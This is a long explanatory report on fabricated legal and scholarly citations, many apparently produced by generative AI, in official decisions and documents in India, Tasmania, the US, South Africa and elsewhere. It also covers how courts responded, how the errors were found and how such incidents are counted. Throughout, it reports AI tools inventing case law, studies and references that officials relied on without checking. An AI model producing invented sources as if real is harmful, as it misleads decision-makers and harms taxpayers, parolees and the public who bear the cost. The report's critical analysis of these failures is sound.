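The judges set aside the whole assessment because the officer had breached natural justice, the basic rules of fair procedure. They also cancelled the tax demand and a penalty notice, and told the officer to decide again by 31 December 2025. The officer had to give the company a hearing and at least seven days' notice of any ruling the new assessment would rely on. The judges did not decide whether either addition was correct. They made no order on costs, so KMG had to pay its own.

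The department did not tell the court that its officer had used AI. The judges wrote that it was up to the officer to show where the rulings had come from, then warned officials who decide cases not to rely blindly on AI results. They evidently suspected a chatbot but made no finding that one had produced the three rulings. ThePrint's *HC quashes I-T assessment order, flags non-existent AI-generated case laws* (2025) quotes "AI-generated" as the court's own description, although the phrase is not in the order.

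### Real rulings about something else

KMG's lawyer could show that the three rulings didn't exist. The citations in a tax order against another Indian company, Marhabba Overseas, are harder to catch. An Additional Commissioner for the central goods and services tax (GST) issued the order on 26 September 2025 and cited rulings to reject four of the company's objections. The company's lawyer looked up the rulings and went through them before the Gujarat High Court on 20 February 2026. Taxheal's *Judicial Warning* (2026) reproduces the result.

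| Company's objection | Ruling cited against it | What the lawyer found |
|---|---|---|
| The tax office sent a notice without the documents behind it | Coastal Container Transporters, Supreme Court | Real, but with a wrong page number, and mainly about classifying a service |
| The tax office skipped a required preliminary form | NKAS Service, Madras High Court | No such Madras ruling; a Jharkhand ruling of almost the same name supports the company |
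| The tax office reopened the investigation too late | Flock (India), Supreme Court | Real, but about tax classification and refunds |
| The company had too little time to respond | Rajasthan State Chemical Works, Gujarat High Court | No such Gujarat ruling; a Supreme Court ruling on manufacturing has almost the same name |

For the last objection, the commissioner also cited a genuine Supreme Court ruling that the lawyer did not dispute.

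None of the four rulings in the table is entirely invented. Two are real cases attributed to the wrong court, much like the chimeric references in İlter's audit. A search by case name would probably find a match for all four. The Jharkhand case is the most damaging, because anybody who had read it would have known it helped the company.

The court accepted the lawyer's account and called the commissioner's reasoning "flawed and deceptive". It wrote that the commissioner appeared to have followed AI-generated citations without reading the judgments. The court was inferring this, since it had only just asked the tax office for a response.

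The judges granted the company interim relief, which protects it until they decide the case. Contrary to Taxheal's headline, the order doesn't send the case back to the tax office. The judges also said that officials needed rules for citing judgments, and asked the tax office's lawyer to address this at the next hearing, on 12 March 2026.

### New instructions for Gujarat's tax officers

Gujarat's tax department issued rules of this kind in August 2026, after another case in the same court. On 15 December 2025, a State Tax Officer in Surat had cancelled the GST registration of Faiz Enterprise, a business with a single owner. In March 2026 the officer refused to restore it, and in May an appeal within the department failed.

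The officer had cited three rulings. Kanoi (2026), in *Gujarat HC Quashes GST Orders Over AI-Cited Non-Existent Judgments*, reports that one of them does not exist. The other two, from the Madras and Calcutta High Courts, had the wrong citations and did not apply to the case.

LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026) reports that the officer admitted in a sworn statement to using AI to draft the order, and apologised. The officer, who was still on probation, blamed inexperience and had since attended a course on drafting with AI. The state offered to restart the whole process. On 20 August, eight months after the business lost its registration, the court quashed the cancellation, the refusal to restore the registration and the appeal decision.

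The department had sent its new instructions to all twelve divisions two days earlier. According to Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders*, officers must now:

- check every ruling, law, rule or circular they find through AI against primary official sources before citing it
- confirm that a judgment is still good law
- find and reproduce the original paragraph if an AI tool has paraphrased a judgment
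- give reasons when they decide that a ruling cited by the taxpayer doesn't apply
- do their own legal reasoning.

The list includes the existence check, the support check and a check that the law is still in force. The court declared that any violation would be contempt of court. However, the instructions bind only Gujarat's state tax officers, so they don't apply to the central GST service, which issued the order against Marhabba, or to the national income tax department, which issued the one against KMG.

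Even when officials have a clear duty to check citations, they can rely on a colleague's without checking them. In February 2026 an income tax official dismissed an appeal by citing six rulings that do not exist. The official told the Delhi High Court that an inspector had supplied them and that a heavy workload had left no time to verify them. Kanoi (2026), in *Delhi HC Sets Aside CIT(A) Order for Relying on Hallucinated Judicial Citations*, reports that the court's researchers found none of the rulings and that the judges also sent for the printed law reports the official had cited.

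### Is one invented ruling enough?

The Bombay judges had several reasons to set aside KMG's assessment, so they did not need to decide whether the invented rulings alone would have been enough. The Supreme Court of India set a very strict rule on that question in *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026).

In August 2024 a company tribunal in Mumbai had opened insolvency proceedings against Essel Infraprojects, which had guaranteed another company's bank loans. The tribunal cited six rulings, and the Supreme Court looked up each of them:

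- Three of the citations match no judgment.
- Two lead to real judgments that don't contain the quoted paragraphs.
- One has the reference number of a different case, along with a paragraph that doesn't exist.

An existence check would have passed the two real judgments. Only comparing the quoted words with the text of the judgments could catch those errors. An appeal tribunal had listed all six rulings in September 2025 without noticing anything wrong.

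On 2 July 2026 the Supreme Court set aside both tribunals' decisions. It held that courts must set aside a decision "even if an iota of fake or hallucinated material enters the decision-making process", whether or not the material affected the result.

Two months later the court applied this rule to a customs officer who had fined Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya Rs 425.28 crore (about 4.25 billion rupees) for declaring natural diamonds as lab-grown, which attract a lower tariff. The penalty order was dated 8 October 2025, two days after the KMG judgment, and the Gujarat High Court upheld it in January 2026.

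Gadiya's lawyers told the Supreme Court that AI had generated several of the judgments and articles in the order. Justice Datta (2026), in *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs. Union of India & Anr*, writes that the judges checked each one. Some did not exist or had fake citations, and some real ones did not support the conclusions the officer drew from them. The government's lawyer did not contest the point.

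The court thought it unnecessary to consider whether Gadiya had broken the law. It set aside the penalty and told a different officer to decide the case afresh, so Gadiya may still have to pay. It left any disciplinary action to the first officer's employer.

India's Supreme Court has also published draft regulations on the use of AI in courts. Supreme Court Observer's *When an AI hallucination enters an executive order* raises the question of whether such safeguards extend to officials in government departments. The diamond case shows that an official's decision can be overturned for the same reason as a tribunal's, but it remains unclear which official has to check what before signing.

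There are good arguments for the strict rule. Nobody can know how much an invented ruling influenced an officer's decision. Under a softer rule, the person affected might have to prove that the decision would have been different without the invented ruling. A strict rule also gives officials a strong reason to check that the rulings they cite exist.

The main argument against setting aside decisions that rest on invented rulings is that doing so can hurt people who did nothing wrong. In the insolvency case, the bank told the Supreme Court that its lawyers had not cited the six invented rulings and that the tribunal had found them itself. The bank still lost an order it had won nearly two years earlier. The Supreme Court tried to limit the damage by keeping everything as it was and asking the tribunal to decide again, preferably within two weeks.

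The rule is easier to defend when the state decides against someone, because the state then bears the consequences of its own mistake, whereas in a dispute between private parties, one of them bears the consequences of the tribunal's mistake.

LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (July 2026) reports that Crown Prosecution Service lawyers in England cited two nonexistent cases in written submissions on an extradition appeal. Mr Justice Sweeting found that the cases had made no difference to the judgment. The prosecutors accepted that AI "may have been" the immediate source of the cases and that people had failed to check them.

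### Tasmania: a ban on claiming innocence

In 2010 a jury convicted Susan Neill-Fraser of murdering her partner, Bob Chappell, on their yacht off Hobart in 2009. She has always said she is innocent, but all her appeals have failed. She left prison on parole in October 2022 after 13 years. The dispute about her parole did not involve a challenge to her conviction.

In December 2024 the Parole Board of Tasmania added a condition to her parole that barred her from communicating with any media outlet, directly or indirectly, to claim that she was innocent or wrongly convicted. The Human Rights Law Centre's *We're fighting Tasmania's parole board gag on free speech* announced a legal challenge, which the centre filed in April 2025.

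In May 2025 the board replaced the condition with a wider one, quoted at length in SmarterArticles' *Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (2026). The new condition covered third parties, written statements, social media, podcasts and any other public media, and barred her from disputing the legitimacy of her conviction or sentence. Taken literally, it could have prevented a lawyer from publicly discussing a new appeal on her behalf. The centre brought further proceedings against the new condition, according to Tasmanian Times' *Susan Neill-Fraser Fights Parole Gag Order in Court* (2025).

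If she had broken the condition, she might have had to serve the last seven years of her sentence in prison, according to Guardian reporting cited by SmarterArticles. By SmarterArticles' own account, that figure may be too low, because time on parole doesn't count towards a sentence if the board revokes the parole. She had served 13 years of a 23-year sentence, so she would then have had ten years left.

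The board gave the distress of Chappell's family as a reason for the ban, and also relied on a "rationale document" written by its secretary. According to The Queenslander's *Murderer’s ‘gag order’ lifted after AI error discovered* (2026), the document listed cases that supposedly supported the decision and examples of similar conditions elsewhere. Neill-Fraser's lawyers told the court that the cases did not exist and that the examples were "AI hallucinations". A board that believed the document would have thought the ban had precedent.

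Her lawyers took a long time to discover this. In October 2025 they asked for access to the documents that had been before the board, as Shepparton News reported. In August 2026 they told the Supreme Court of Tasmania that the cases were not real. The board withdrew the condition on 25 August, as Pulse Tasmania reported in *Parole board lifts media gag order on Susan Neill-Fraser, law centre says*.

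The withdrawal left open whether the ban had ever been lawful. At a hearing on 15 September, the State of Tasmania conceded that both versions of the condition were invalid. It accepted that the conditions were uncertain, ambiguous and legally unreasonable, that the board had denied Neill-Fraser procedural fairness before imposing them, and that the board had relied on the document with the nonexistent cases. Justice Stephen Estcourt declared the conditions invalid. In 2021 he was the only one of three judges who wanted to quash her conviction, but that is very unlikely to have affected this result, because the state no longer defended the ban.

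It is not certain that AI invented the cases. The Human Rights Law Centre describes them as "likely" AI hallucinations. The Point, an Australian news site, also uses the word "likely" in its report, but its headline calls the case law AI-generated without qualification. Tasmania's Attorney-General, Guy Barnett, said he would ask the head of the board to explain how the inaccurate information arose. He also had the Department of Justice remind its employees to follow its AI policy.

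The Tasmanian government has since commissioned the advisory firm KordaMentha to carry out an independent review of the board. *Tasmania Parole Board to undergo independent review of governance* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the firm will examine how the board analyses the information it receives, and any instance of inaccurate or unreliable AI-generated material being presented to it. Other parole cases could therefore come to light. The firm is not allowed to decide whether any individual broke an employment, statutory or professional duty.

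As of 28 October 2026, the reviewer had not yet delivered a final report to the Attorney-General and the head of the Department of Justice. A week earlier, the Supreme Court of Tasmania's guidelines on generative AI had taken effect. They apply to people who produce documents for proceedings in that court, so they would not have covered a paper that the parole board's secretary wrote for the board.

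### Who noticed, and how long it took

The table compares the cases. The time for Marhabba runs until the court granted interim relief, and the time for Neill-Fraser runs until the board withdrew the condition.

| Case | Time in effect | Who raised the error | Did the citations alone undo the decision? | Evidence of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMG Wires | 6 months | Company's lawyer | No | Court implied it |
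| Marhabba Overseas | 5 months | Company's lawyer | Court had yet to decide | Court inferred it |
| Faiz Enterprise | 8 months | Apparently the owner's lawyer | Largely, once the state agreed to start again | Officer admitted it |
| Essel Infraprojects | 22 months | Lawyer for a suspended director | Yes | Court inferred it |
| Gadiya | 11 months | His lawyers | Yes | Court inferred it |
| Neill-Fraser | 20 months | Her lawyers | No | State accepted it as likely |

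The people affected, or their lawyers, had to find the errors themselves. The decisions against Faiz Enterprise, Essel Infraprojects and Gadiya had each survived an appeal before anyone acted on the citations. The Supreme Court of India explains that courts trust the lawyers who appear before them to cite real cases, and that checking every citation would be a great burden. An appeal body may well place the same trust in the official whose decision it is reviewing.

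Cases discovered in this way don't show how common the problem is, because they involve only people whose lawyers looked up the citations. Somebody who received a small tax bill that cited an invented ruling would probably just pay, because a court case would cost more than the tax. SmarterArticles makes a similar point about bodies whose decisions are rarely challenged. The parole board's reasoning was also in an internal document that Neill-Fraser's lawyers had to request, whereas the tax and customs officers put their citations in the orders themselves.

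Correcting the mistake was expensive for people who had not made it. KMG had to pay for a high court case and then go through the assessment again. The Human Rights Law Centre brought Neill-Fraser's challenge, and The Queenslander's report of the final hearing mentions no order on costs. The public also pays for officials to make the same decisions twice and for the review the Tasmanian government has commissioned.

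KMG and Neill-Fraser would probably have won even if every citation had been genuine. The officer who assessed KMG ignored a supplier's reply and gave no warning of the larger addition. The board in Neill-Fraser's case treated her unfairly and wrote a condition too vague to follow. The invented rulings still mattered because they made weak decisions appear to have legal support. Under the Supreme Court of India's later rule, those rulings alone would now be enough to undo KMG's assessment.

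These faults also helped to hide the invented rulings. KMG had no warning of the addition for its directors' loans, so it had no chance to look up the three rulings before the assessment became final. The Bombay judges ordered the officer to give seven days' notice of any ruling, which lets the taxpayer, who has the strongest reason to check a citation, do so before the decision takes effect. Notice would help little in a case like Marhabba's unless the taxpayer could also read the judgments, since most of the errors there become apparent only when somebody opens the ruling.

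## Invented studies in a US agency's funding notices

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) invited applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. It set new conditions for all applicants, including that every project must teach "body literacy". HHS cited seven articles on the subject, and at least two of them appear not to exist.

Hennepin County in Minnesota and King County in Washington State sued in July, along with two non-profits, Planned Parenthood of the Heartland and the sex-education group SIECUS. On 19 August Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia temporarily blocked the conditions. His 61-page *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) gives his reasons.

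### Proven courses and new ideas

Congress has funded the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program since 2010 and gave it $101 million for 2026. By law, the courses it pays for must be medically accurate, suit the age of the participants and reduce teenage pregnancy. After administrative costs, the money goes to two kinds of project:

- Tier 1, with 75% of the money, is for repeating courses that rigorous evaluation has already shown to work.
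- Tier 2, with 25%, is for developing and testing new approaches. A course that proves effective can then qualify for Tier 1.

Congress set aside another $35 million for courses that teach only abstinence.

HHS published a notice for each tier on 23 June, with applications due a month later. The Tier 1 notice is *Replicating Effective Teen Pregnancy Prevention (TPP) Programs* (2026), and the Tier 2 notice is *Rigorous Impact Evaluation of Programs to Prevent Teen Pregnancy* (2026). Both require abstinence education and body literacy, which HHS defined as being able to understand how a healthy body works. The Tier 1 notice calls for separate lessons on male and female reproductive health, which would cover the pros and cons of suppressing the ovaries to treat menstrual problems, and how repeated arousal "may affect neural development".

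Body literacy was a poor fit for Tier 1 because projects had to repeat a proven course, and none existed for the subject. HHS wrote in the notice that there was a "near absence" of standards for teaching it. According to evidence that HHS did not contest, no existing course centred on body literacy and also met the other new conditions.

### Seven citations, two or five fabrications

HHS claimed in the notices that girls who learn body literacy are much more likely to remain abstinent than their "body-illiterate peers". Kate Talmor, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, looked for the seven articles HHS cited and reported the results in a sworn declaration, which Cooper quotes. Talmor could not find five of them as cited. Of those five, two "appear to be completely made up" and three have titles similar to those of real articles in different journals.

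The news site Crosscheck reports in *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) that the authors HHS named for those three are real people who wrote the similar articles. Nobody challenged the remaining two citations, though that doesn't prove they support HHS's claims.

Hennepin County's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion* (2026) also argues that the similar articles would not support HHS's claims even if HHS had meant to cite them. According to Crosscheck, one is about rates of sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners, but HHS had cited it on the sexual decisions of adolescents. Another reviews family planning methods based on tracking fertility, but HHS had cited it for the claim about girls who abstain from sex.

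How many of the seven are fabricated depends on the definition. A lenient check passes a citation if it recognisably refers to a real article, even one published in a different journal from the one cited. A stricter check passes it only if the details as written identify one real work.

| Citations | Lenient existence check | Must identify one real work | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with no matching article | Fail | Fail | – |
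| Three with the wrong journal | Pass | Fail | No, according to the plaintiffs |
| Two others | Not challenged | Not challenged | Not challenged |

The fabrication rate is 2 in 7 (29%) on the lenient check and 5 in 7 (71%) on the stricter rule. Walters and Wilder would presumably have counted two, because they treated a wrong journal title as an error. İlter might well have counted five, having classed references that combine parts of real publications as fabricated.

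The lower figure also depends on a guess about which articles HHS meant. If HHS did not mean the similar ones, all five are fabricated under either definition. The choice of definition affects the statistics, but it would matter little to an applicant looking for evidence, who would find none in any of the five.

Talmor was working for one side, so a neutral librarian's check would have been better evidence. But HHS had the chance to produce the articles, and the opinion records no attempt to do so. Cooper wrote only that the studies "appear" not to exist or not to support the claims.

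### The duty to give reasons

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a US court can set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary and capricious". The court can't substitute its own policy, and Cooper wrote that HHS was entitled to its own views on teenage pregnancy. But the agency's action has to be reasonable, and the agency has to explain it. An agency fails this test if it:

- relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
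- ignores an important part of the problem
- gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence before it
- reaches a conclusion too implausible to be a difference of opinion or the product of expertise.

An agency that changes its policy must also acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, although it needn't prove that the new policy is better.

Courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it acted. At the hearing, the government's lawyer said not every project had to cover abstinence or body literacy. Cooper rejected this because the notices said the opposite. Under the same rule, HHS probably couldn't have saved the notices by presenting seven better studies in court. It would have had to publish a new decision that relied on them.

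HHS had already lost a similar case. In October 2025 another judge on the same court struck down the agency's earlier guidance for the Program, partly because HHS had given no reasoned explanation for it. HHS did not appeal, and it put several of the same requirements into the 2026 notices.

### How much depended on the citations?

Very little of the ruling depends on the seven citations, which Cooper discusses on one page. He found the policy likely to be arbitrary for many other reasons. HHS told applicants not to "normalize" sexual activity among minors but did not define the term, so they could only guess what they were allowed to teach. HHS required abstinence education everywhere without addressing the evidence that such education generally doesn't work. It also cut Tier 1 projects from five years to two and gave bonus points to applicants who had never held a grant, without explaining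 either change.

Cooper thought parts of the policy also seemed to violate the statute that funds the Program, especially the body-literacy requirement in Tier 1. He did not decide that question because the plaintiffs had an even stronger argument that the policy was arbitrary. The statute still mattered to that argument because it shows what Congress wanted the money to achieve.

HHS would very probably have lost even if all seven citations had been accurate. A real study finding that body-literate girls stay abstinent longer would not have given Tier 1 projects a tested course to repeat. Such a study could have helped more with Tier 2, where HHS had to explain why every experimental project should use this one approach.

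Crosscheck is only partly right to argue that the fabrications appear exactly where the law required evidence, because HHS needed reasons for its other conditions too. The plaintiffs' brief points out that HHS cited nothing at all for the lessons on arousal or menstrual treatment. Applicants can notice missing citations more easily than false ones.

### The order and what followed

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) bars HHS from implementing the policy until the court makes a final ruling. HHS may still award grants under the previous rules.

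The order did not restore the grants that HHS had already cancelled. On 26 June, three days after publishing the notices, HHS ended 53 of the Program's 67 existing grants, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026). Cooper was unsure whether he had the power to reinstate them. If the grant agreements count as contracts, disputes about the money may belong in the Court of Federal Claims instead.

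HealthDay's headline *Community Health Grants Spared for Now* (2026) is misleading, because Planned Parenthood of the Heartland had already announced ten layoffs and King County expected to lose most of the value of a three-year study.

These losses can't be blamed directly on the invented studies. In the cancellation letters that Cooper describes, HHS objected to courses that "normalize" teenage sex or say too little about the risks of birth control. But the cancelled grants were to pay for the new projects, which would have had to teach body literacy.

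HHS did not respond to The Washington Post's request for comment, HealthDay reports. It had not appealed by 1 September, according to Crosscheck. On 2 September the plaintiffs asked the court to hold the Program's funds, presumably so the money would still be available if they won. HHS responded on 11 September. The latest filing in Georgetown Law's list is the plaintiffs' reply of 16 September, so the outcome of their request is unclear.

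### Did AI invent the studies?

Cooper called the faulty references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", an inference from how the citations look. The opinion contains no evidence about how HHS wrote the notices. Cooper didn't need any, because an invented study is just as bad a reason whether a person or an AI invented it.

The inference is plausible because language models often combine real authors with altered titles and the wrong journals, as in many of the fabricated references that İlter found. HealthDay also points to the White House's 2025 report on children's health, which cited several nonexistent studies. But people make mistakes in references too, so how strong the inference is depends on how much more often AI makes each kind of error than people do.

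Suppose that, before looking at the citations, somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that the writer of a document used AI. Suppose also that 10% of documents written with AI cite a nonexistent study, compared with 0.1% of those written without it. Finding such a citation raises the chance of AI use to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.001) = 99%

The three wrong journals are surely weaker evidence of AI use than the two missing studies. Suppose, for illustration, that wrong journals occur in 30% of documents written with AI and 10% of the others. Finding one would then raise the chance that AI was used from 50% to only 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%. Nobody knows the real percentages for government notices. Citing a real study that doesn't support the claim is even weaker evidence, because people have always done that.

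Even strong evidence that AI was used wouldn't show who used it. An HHS employee might have asked a chatbot for references, or copied them from a document by someone else who had.

### A lawyer who denied using AI

In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found that a brief in a criminal appeal cited two nonexistent cases. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist and that she had not checked them properly, but could not explain how they got into the brief. She said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of it. The court struck the citations and the arguments that went with them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It did not decide where the citations came from, because lawyers must check their citations whether or not they use AI.

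Her denial isn't conclusive, because it may be mistaken and it covers only the writing. A lawyer could write every word herself and still cite a case from an AI-generated summary at the top of her search results.

Axis Intelligence nevertheless included the case in its *LLM Production Incident Tracker*, a public list of failures by AI systems. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that the entry accurately mentioned the lawyer's denial but named generative AI as the system involved. Axis's published rules exclude judgments that find false citations without establishing their origin, so the case should not have been listed.

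Axis screens cases with a text-matching rule and a language model that must supply an exact quotation from the document. Its editors can also add cases by hand, and Newsroom America could not determine how this one was added. Requiring a quotation would not have prevented the mistake, because the judgment mentions generative AI and false citations. But it doesn't show that AI was responsible, so it doesn't support the entry.

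### What counts of AI incidents measure

The rule for including cases can change the tracker's total far more than one wrong entry among its 48. For example, the two American cases and the six from India and Tasmania compared earlier give different counts under different rules. If the person responsible must have admitted to using AI, only one case counts, the Gujarat tax case of Faiz Enterprise. If it is also enough that a court suggested AI was the source, or that the state accepted it probably was, seven count. All eight count if the only requirement is that citations were false or badly wrong.

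A tracker that counts only proven AI use will miss many real incidents, because officials and lawyers have good reason not to admit using AI and courts can usually decide a case without asking. If the tracker instead treats every invented citation as AI-generated, its total will include human mistakes and inventions, and could also rise just because more lawyers have started looking up citations.

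Trackers could avoid much of this by recording the fault and its origin in separate columns. *State v. Smith* would be listed as two nonexistent citations, with AI use denied and the origin undecided. *Hennepin County* would be listed as two apparently nonexistent articles and three attributed to the wrong journal, with a note that the judge inferred AI use. Researchers could use the first column to count false citations in official documents and the second to count how many had been traced to AI.

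## A national policy withdrawn over its references: South Africa

On 10 April 2026, South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published a draft national policy on AI and gave the public until 10 June to comment. The draft proposed seven new institutions, including a National AI Commission and an insurance fund for people harmed by AI. On 26 April the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft because its reference list contained sources that do not exist. This was apparently the first time a government had formally withdrawn an official document over citations invented by AI.

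### Six entries out of 67

The news site News24 first reported the story. *Call for comments on and withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a journal article, attributes the News24 report to Brederode and Moser and dates it 25 April. According to TechCentral, at least six of the 67 entries in the policy's reference list cited journals that do not exist or articles that real journals had never published.

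The real journals included *AI & Society*, the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* and the *South African Journal of Philosophy*. Their editors each told News24 that the journal had never published the cited article. This is much stronger evidence than a failed search, because an editor can check a complete record of what the journal has published.

Malatsi announced the withdrawal the next day. In a statement quoted in SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he said that the department had confirmed the fictitious sources, and that the failure was "not a mere technical issue". He said the "most plausible explanation" was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without proper verification. He was more definite in his budget speech in May, telling MPs that generative AI "was used irresponsibly" in the drafting.

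A government spokesperson did not announce Cabinet's approval of the withdrawal until 5 June, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). ITWeb reports that the formal notice in the Government Gazette is dated 12 June, two days after the comment period was due to end.

### How the references got through

Cabinet had approved the draft for public comment in March, after the department and the minister's office worked on it. At a parliamentary hearing on 26 May, Malatsi said the department had learned of the invented references from News24. ITWeb quotes him as admitting "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference". He repeated the point in September, in a remark that became the headline of Whitehead (2026), *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*.

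One person spending five minutes on each reference could have looked up all 67 in less than six hours, and a few failed lookups would have been enough reason to delay publication.

The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told MPs that officials had used ChatGPT to edit the document. She also said that the department had found the source of the fictitious references, but did not say what it was. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* says more cautiously that the department had traced where the problem "may have entered" the process. Editing could have introduced the references, since a chatbot asked to tidy an incomplete list may invent the missing details, but they could equally have been in the draft already.

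The department suspended two officials as a precaution while it investigated. Jordan-Dyani stressed that this did not imply guilt, and some MPs worried that the two would become scapegoats for a lack of oversight higher up. The Citizen reported in May that the investigations were nearly complete, but the department had not announced an outcome when the formal withdrawal appeared in June.

### The redraft

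Malatsi appointed an unpaid panel of seven experts, chaired by the AI researcher Benjamin Rosman of Wits University in Johannesburg. The panel advises the department, which writes the new draft. One of the panel's tasks is to recommend "verified, published sources to replace fictitious citations" (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy*).

That task alone would be a poor remedy. If officials keep a proposal and then look for a real article to support it, the reference will pass an existence check and perhaps a support check, but the evidence will have played no part in the decision. The panel's other tasks reduce this risk, because it must also assess whether the policy positions are sound and can recommend removing whole sections.

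South Africa still has no national AI policy. In May the department planned to send the new draft to Cabinet by November 2026, publish it for comment in January 2027 and finish the policy by the end of the financial year in March. That schedule had slipped by September, when Malatsi promised only that a draft would reach Cabinet by the end of the financial year, according to Schutters (2026) in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*. *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that the public can comment only after that. In late November officials told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the redraft, according to Whitehead (2026) in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*.

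### A second list, at Home Affairs

Within days of the withdrawal, invented references turned up in another Cabinet-approved document, a white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees. News24 found problems with 102 of the white paper's 148 references, according to Briefly News' *Home Affairs Minister suspends 2 senior officials for AI hallucinations* (2026).

The Department of Home Affairs kept the white paper and withdrew only the reference list. In its statement, *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use*, the department says that the body of the paper doesn't cite any of the references, so somebody seems to have generated the list and attached it afterwards. It concludes that the proposed reforms are "not materially affected".

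That is believable, because a source that nobody used can't have influenced the reforms. But it also means that readers couldn't tell from the list which evidence supported which reform, even where the entries were real. No claim was attached to any of the sources, so a support check would have been impossible.

### Four documents from elsewhere

The White House published its *Make America Healthy Again* report on children's health in May 2025. Reporters found that it cited nonexistent studies and gave wrong authors and journals for others. The Washington Post also found that some of the web addresses contained "oaicite", a marker ChatGPT can leave behind when somebody copies its references. The marker is more direct evidence of AI use than a citation's style. The press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called the errors "formatting issues", and a corrected version replaced the report within hours.

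In Australia, the consulting firm Deloitte reviewed a system for penalising unemployed people who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. Academics found invented references and quotations in the review. Deloitte acknowledged in September 2025 that generative AI had caused errors in the footnotes and reference list, issued a corrected edition and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The whole fee was about A$440,000, or roughly US$290,000, and some accounts mistake the US dollar figure for the refund.

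Deloitte also wrote a 526-page plan for health staffing in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. A local news site, The Independent, reported in November 2025 that it contained fake citations. The province had paid almost C$1.6 million, which some reports give as $1.2 million, apparently a rough conversion to US dollars. Deloitte corrected the citations and reissued the plan.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, admitted that two reports on cyber threats it published in 2025 contained sources invented by AI. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German public university, had found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of the reports were incorrect, according to the magazine Der Spiegel. ENISA's job is to assess whether information about attacks is reliable, so it presumably had staff who could have checked the links.

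### Did the conclusions change too?

| Document | Who exposed the errors | Remedy | Change to the conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| South African AI policy | News24 | Withdrawal and redraft | Not yet known |
| South African white paper | News24 | Reference list withdrawn | None |
| US health report | Reporters | Replacement within hours | At least one figure removed |
| Deloitte, Australia | Academics and the press | Revised edition, partial refund | Recommendations kept |
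| Deloitte, Canada | The Independent | Revised edition | Recommendations kept |
| ENISA threat reports | University researchers | Errors admitted | None reported |

Calling such errors "formatting issues" can mislead, as the US report shows. The first version gave a percentage for how often doctors overprescribe steroids for mild asthma, and cited a study that doesn't exist. The corrected version drops the percentage and leaves only the claim that there is evidence of overprescription. Fixing a formatting error would not have changed the number. The White House evidently had no source for it, so anyone who had already quoted it was repeating a statistic with no known origin.

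Replacing a reference without changing the claim is harder to interpret. The authors may have had good evidence and cited it badly, or they may have looked for it only after somebody complained. Chris Rudge, a law academic who exposed errors in the Australian review, noticed that the new edition sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones. He took this as a sign that the original claim had not been based on any particular source. That inference is reasonable but not certain, since a firm under scrutiny might also add references to be safe.

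The Australian department said the substance of Deloitte's review and its recommendations stood. Rudge argued that nobody could trust recommendations built on such a method. Both positions go too far. A recommendation can be sound even if some of its footnotes are not, but somebody has to check the claims that relied on the invented sources, and a general assurance doesn't show that anyone did.

Malatsi told MPs that the substance of the draft "had not been widely contested" until News24's report. This is weak evidence that the proposals were good, because only 16 of the 61 days planned for public comment had passed, and many organisations comment near the deadline. Some critics also objected to the draft without mentioning its references. Before the withdrawal, the technology investor Stafford Masie warned in an open letter that the draft put regulation ahead of investment in infrastructure.

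Withdrawal makes most sense for a draft, because no benefit or permit depends on it yet. It does delay the policy, in this case by at least several months. For a finished report, a revised edition can be enough if it lists every removed reference and explains what happened to the claim each one supported. Without that list, readers have to compare the two versions line by line. A refund compensates whoever paid for the report but doesn't help people who relied on it.

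In the US, a court may also intervene. One did so over the health department's 2026 funding notices, though mostly for reasons other than the invented studies.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

Six of the 67 references in the South African AI policy (9.0%) are known to be fabricated. In the ENISA report, 26 of the 492 footnotes (5.3%) are incorrect. These percentages don't show that South Africa's department was almost twice as careless as ENISA.

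As in the tests of chatbots, the rate depends on which errors are counted. The South African figure covers references that match no real source. The German researchers counted every incorrect footnote, which could include a broken link to a real page. If half of the 26 incorrect footnotes were broken links to real pages, the share of fabricated sources would be 13/492, or 2.6%.

Both counts may be incomplete. TechCentral writes that "at least" six references were fabricated, while Malatsi spoke of a maximum of six, so 9.0% is a minimum in one account and a maximum in the other. If a full check found four more, the rate would be 10/67, or 14.9%. The counts also use different units, because a reference list normally names each source once, while a report can cite the same source, good or bad, in many footnotes.

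The white paper's rate is much higher, at 102 of 148 references (68.9%). Briefly News describes these references as impossible to verify or trace, and İlter's audit showed that many real sources can end up in that category. But the department accepted that the list contained apparent hallucinations, and careless searching is unlikely to explain most of the 102.

### New duties to check

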